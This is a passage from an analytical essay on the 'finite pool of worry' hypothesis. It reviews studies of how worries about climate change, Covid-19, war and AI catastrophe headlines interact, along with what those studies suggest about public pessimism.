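Expecting the end of the world is also not quite the same as pessimism. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than others to see it as a step towards something better, and StudyFinds reports that the five beliefs are distinct from general pessimism. A scale described on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog comes closer to measuring pessimism. Its questions include how bright or dark people think America's future will be and whether the country can overcome its problems. The average score was about 0.6, where 1 is the most pessimistic, and 56% of people scored above the average. About half of any group will usually score above its average, so the 56%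 is weak evidence for the blog's claim that extreme pessimism is not a fringe belief. The average score is more informative and suggests moderate gloom.

Billet says in UBC's press release that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. His own results don't support this very well, since people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, were more willing to back extreme action. Similarly, many of the Californian students L'Engle and colleagues surveyed talked of doom but still had faith in collective action.

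### Worries that rise together

If gloom makes every risk look worse, people who worry about one thing should also worry about most other things. Vercammen, Oswald and Lawrance (2023) tested something close to this in *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions*. Between August and October 2020, they asked 539 people aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom how often they worried about the effect of eight issues on their own future. People who worried more often about any one issue tended to worry more often about each of the others.

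But the strength of the link varied a lot. In the table, 0 means no relationship between two worries and 1 means a perfect one.

| Worry about … | Correlation with worry about climate change | Correlation with worry about personal finances |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Covid-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The economy | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Personal relationships | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Personal finances | 0.14 | – |
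| Study or school | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Career | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Vercammen and colleagues suggest that climate worry may come from a person's general tendency to worry about threats. The correlations support this only in part. If it were so, climate worry should be linked about as closely to worry about money as to worry about politics, but the link with politics is much stronger. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much two worries have in common, and by this measure climate worry shares about 21% of its variation with worry about politics, 2% with worry about money and 1% with worry about a career.

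The worries seem to form two loose groups, one about private life (money, career and relationships) and one about public affairs (climate change and politics). Worry about the economy is tied to both. Surveys show a similar gap between how people see their own lives and how they see the world. A gloomy view of public affairs may well make climate change look worse, but it seems to have little to do with worry about finding a job.

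The close link between climate change and politics has several possible explanations. People who distrust politicians may doubt that anyone will deal with climate change, or climate change may have caused their distrust. Some people may worry about both because they follow the news more. The first explanation fits the United States, where Democrats became more pessimistic about climate action while their beliefs about the climate hardly changed.

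For most of these young people, the most pressing personal worries were careers and money. Climate change was the most frequent worry only among the 10% with high climate distress. Few people mentioned climate change when Vercammen and colleagues invited them to write about their hopes for the future. Of 151 usable comments, 73 were about Covid-19, 49 about the economy and 37 about the environment.

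It is hard to tell cause from effect in the link between climate distress and mental health. The odds of having high rather than low climate distress were about three times as great for people with a current diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition as for people with no such history. Vercammen and colleagues think climate distress may damage mental health, poor mental health may make people more distressed about the climate, or both. Yet after they accounted for climate distress and other factors, people with more symptoms of general anxiety worried less about climate change relative to their other worries. Very anxious people probably worry so much about other things that climate change doesn't stand out.

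The sample was not representative. About six in ten participants were women, and the researchers recruited many of them through youth groups, charities and social media. The survey also took place during the pandemic and did not include AI. Some people may tend to choose "often" for any worry, which would make worries about all eight issues correlate positively even without a shared gloomy outlook.

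### Where the finite pool of worry comes from

The finite pool of worry hypothesis predicts that as people worry more about one issue, they worry less about others. If worry instead spreads from one issue to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation, each new fear could make the others worse.

*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) traces the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry to 1991 research by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. Its main evidence about the climate comes from an experiment in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario differed only in adding a forecast of bad weather caused by La Niña, a recurring cooling of the Pacific Ocean. The farmers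 became more worried about the climate but less worried about politics, which had not changed.

Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47). Among young people in Britain, the same two worries were positively correlated (+0.46). The difference may come from the task. The farmers were deciding what to plant for one season, so they had a reason to concentrate on the risk that mattered most to that decision. The young Britons had no decision to make and were reporting how often various issues worried them. The idea of a finite pool of worry may therefore describe how people weigh risks when they have to act better than it describes their general mood.

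Weber also thought that Americans' greater fear of terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks had reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. Later research on the 2008 recession also gave the hypothesis some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that studies in Britain and the United States linked the recession to lower concern about climate change. But a recession can lower concern in other ways. For example, it can make climate policies seem too expensive, and people may then persuade themselves that the problem is less serious.

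### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 was a better test because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

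In June 2020, Evensen and colleagues also asked which of the two was the bigger threat to the future.

| Bigger threat to the future of … | Covid-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

During the pandemic, respondents put climate change level with Covid-19 as a threat to their country and far ahead of it as a threat to the world. The same people answered both questions, so the comparison confirms that asking about the world instead of the country favours climate change.

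However, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Twitter users had turned their attention elsewhere, while people in the survey thought climate change was about as serious as before.

The survey measured beliefs about how serious climate change is, and people can think a problem is serious without worrying about it. Climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys might also have raised concern and hidden a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, since few people were directly involved in such events, while Covid-19 affected everyone.

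Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked directly about worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, whose hypothesis they were testing, was one of the researchers.

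*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an earlier poster by the same team, draws on about 15,000 survey responses collected between December 2019 and August 2020 from people interviewed more than once. It describes a pattern of "worry begets worry". When a person became more worried about Covid-19, the same person also tended to be more worried about climate change. Worry about terrorism also rose along with Covid-19 cases, although terrorism has even less to do with a virus than climate change does.

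These repeated interviews give better evidence about cause than a single survey can. A permanently gloomy temperament can explain why some people worry more than others, but not why one person's worries rise together from month to month. A new fear may make people more worried about other subjects, or a temporary low mood, perhaps caused by lockdowns, lost income or isolation, may raise several fears at once.

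Other studies disagree about whether worry rose or fell, but most of the changes are small. In a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people, worry about climate change fell slightly during the first year of the pandemic (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022, *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*). Stefkovics et al. (2024) found that climate concern rose strongly across 28 European countries between 2016 and 2021, though only slightly between 2020 and 2021.

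The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from social media. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, which found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher. The researchers see this as evidence of a finite pool of worry. But tweets show only what people choose to write in public, so if the angriest climate activists had switched to tweeting about the pandemic, the remaining climate tweets would have been calmer even if nobody had become less worried.

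Studies of war also give mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one experiment in which mentioning Covid-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, and another in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. Neither experiment measured worry about climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that this worry falls during armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence for the hypothesis as mixed.

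Many Ukrainians still worried about climate change during the war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023, in which 52% said the war had changed their lives completely and 49% were rather or very worried about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. When Gallup asked Ukrainians for their country's most important problem, most named safety, so the answers could hardly reflect a worry about climate that half the population may have had.

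If people can worry about more problems than they can pay attention to at once, a new alarm about AI should change the answers to some survey questions more than others. Fewer people would name climate change when asked an open question, or pick it from a list that allows only a few choices, because AI would be on their minds. The share who call climate change serious when asked about it separately would stay about the same. A journalist who saw only the first kind of result might report that fear of AI had replaced fear of climate change, when people were worried about both.

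### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often argue that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from harm AI already does, such as spreading false information or reproducing bias. This argument is similar to the finite pool of worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

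Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if they came from the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

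The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
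| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and most of the differences were increases. The exception is the 0.42-point drop in May in how much people thought present harms would matter. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A single unrepeated result is therefore weak evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms.

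People in the June experiment also thought that present harms were more likely than a catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. This was true in every group, including the one that had just read about the end of humanity.

These results cover only individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A government department may have to choose between two problems even if voters can worry about both.

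We can learn less from the experiments about climate change. A headline about AI destroying humanity reminds people of AI in general, so it isn't surprising that they don't forget AI's other harms, but it doesn't remind them of floods or heatwaves. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important people considered other issues facing society, which is closer to the question, but they don't discuss the answers in their article. The pandemic studies are better evidence that a new fear would leave worry about the climate much as it was.

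Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different messages about AI and argue that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. Warnings about extinction may be less effective because, they argue, people find little in them to connect with their own lives. If AI is making people gloomier about their own future, news about jobs is therefore a more likely cause than news about human extinction.

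### From worry to pessimism

More worry doesn't necessarily make people more pessimistic. Americans' hopes for their own lives held up in 2020 despite Covid-19 and high climate worry, perhaps because people expected the pandemic to pass. Fear of AI could have a more lasting effect, because few people expect AI to go away and many expect it to become more powerful.

Hoes and Gilardi measured people's ratings of AI and, in their second experiment, their feelings towards it. Trippenbach et al. studied concern about AI. Neither study measured whether people had become less hopeful about their own lives, their country or the world, so neither can show that AI causes pessimism. Evensen et al. and Sisco et al. followed people over time, but they compared worries with one another, not with general optimism.

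Hoes and Gilardi could easily have added Gallup's question about life in five years to their experiments, but it would have detected only a fairly large effect. With four equal groups, the June experiment would have had about 1,200 people in each. If 60% of the control group were optimists, it would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop of between five and six points. Gallup's share of optimists fell by nine points over five years, so five headlines would have to cause more than half of that fall in a few minutes for the experiment to detect it reliably. It would probably miss a drop of one or two points, which could still matter if people read such headlines every week and the effect built up.
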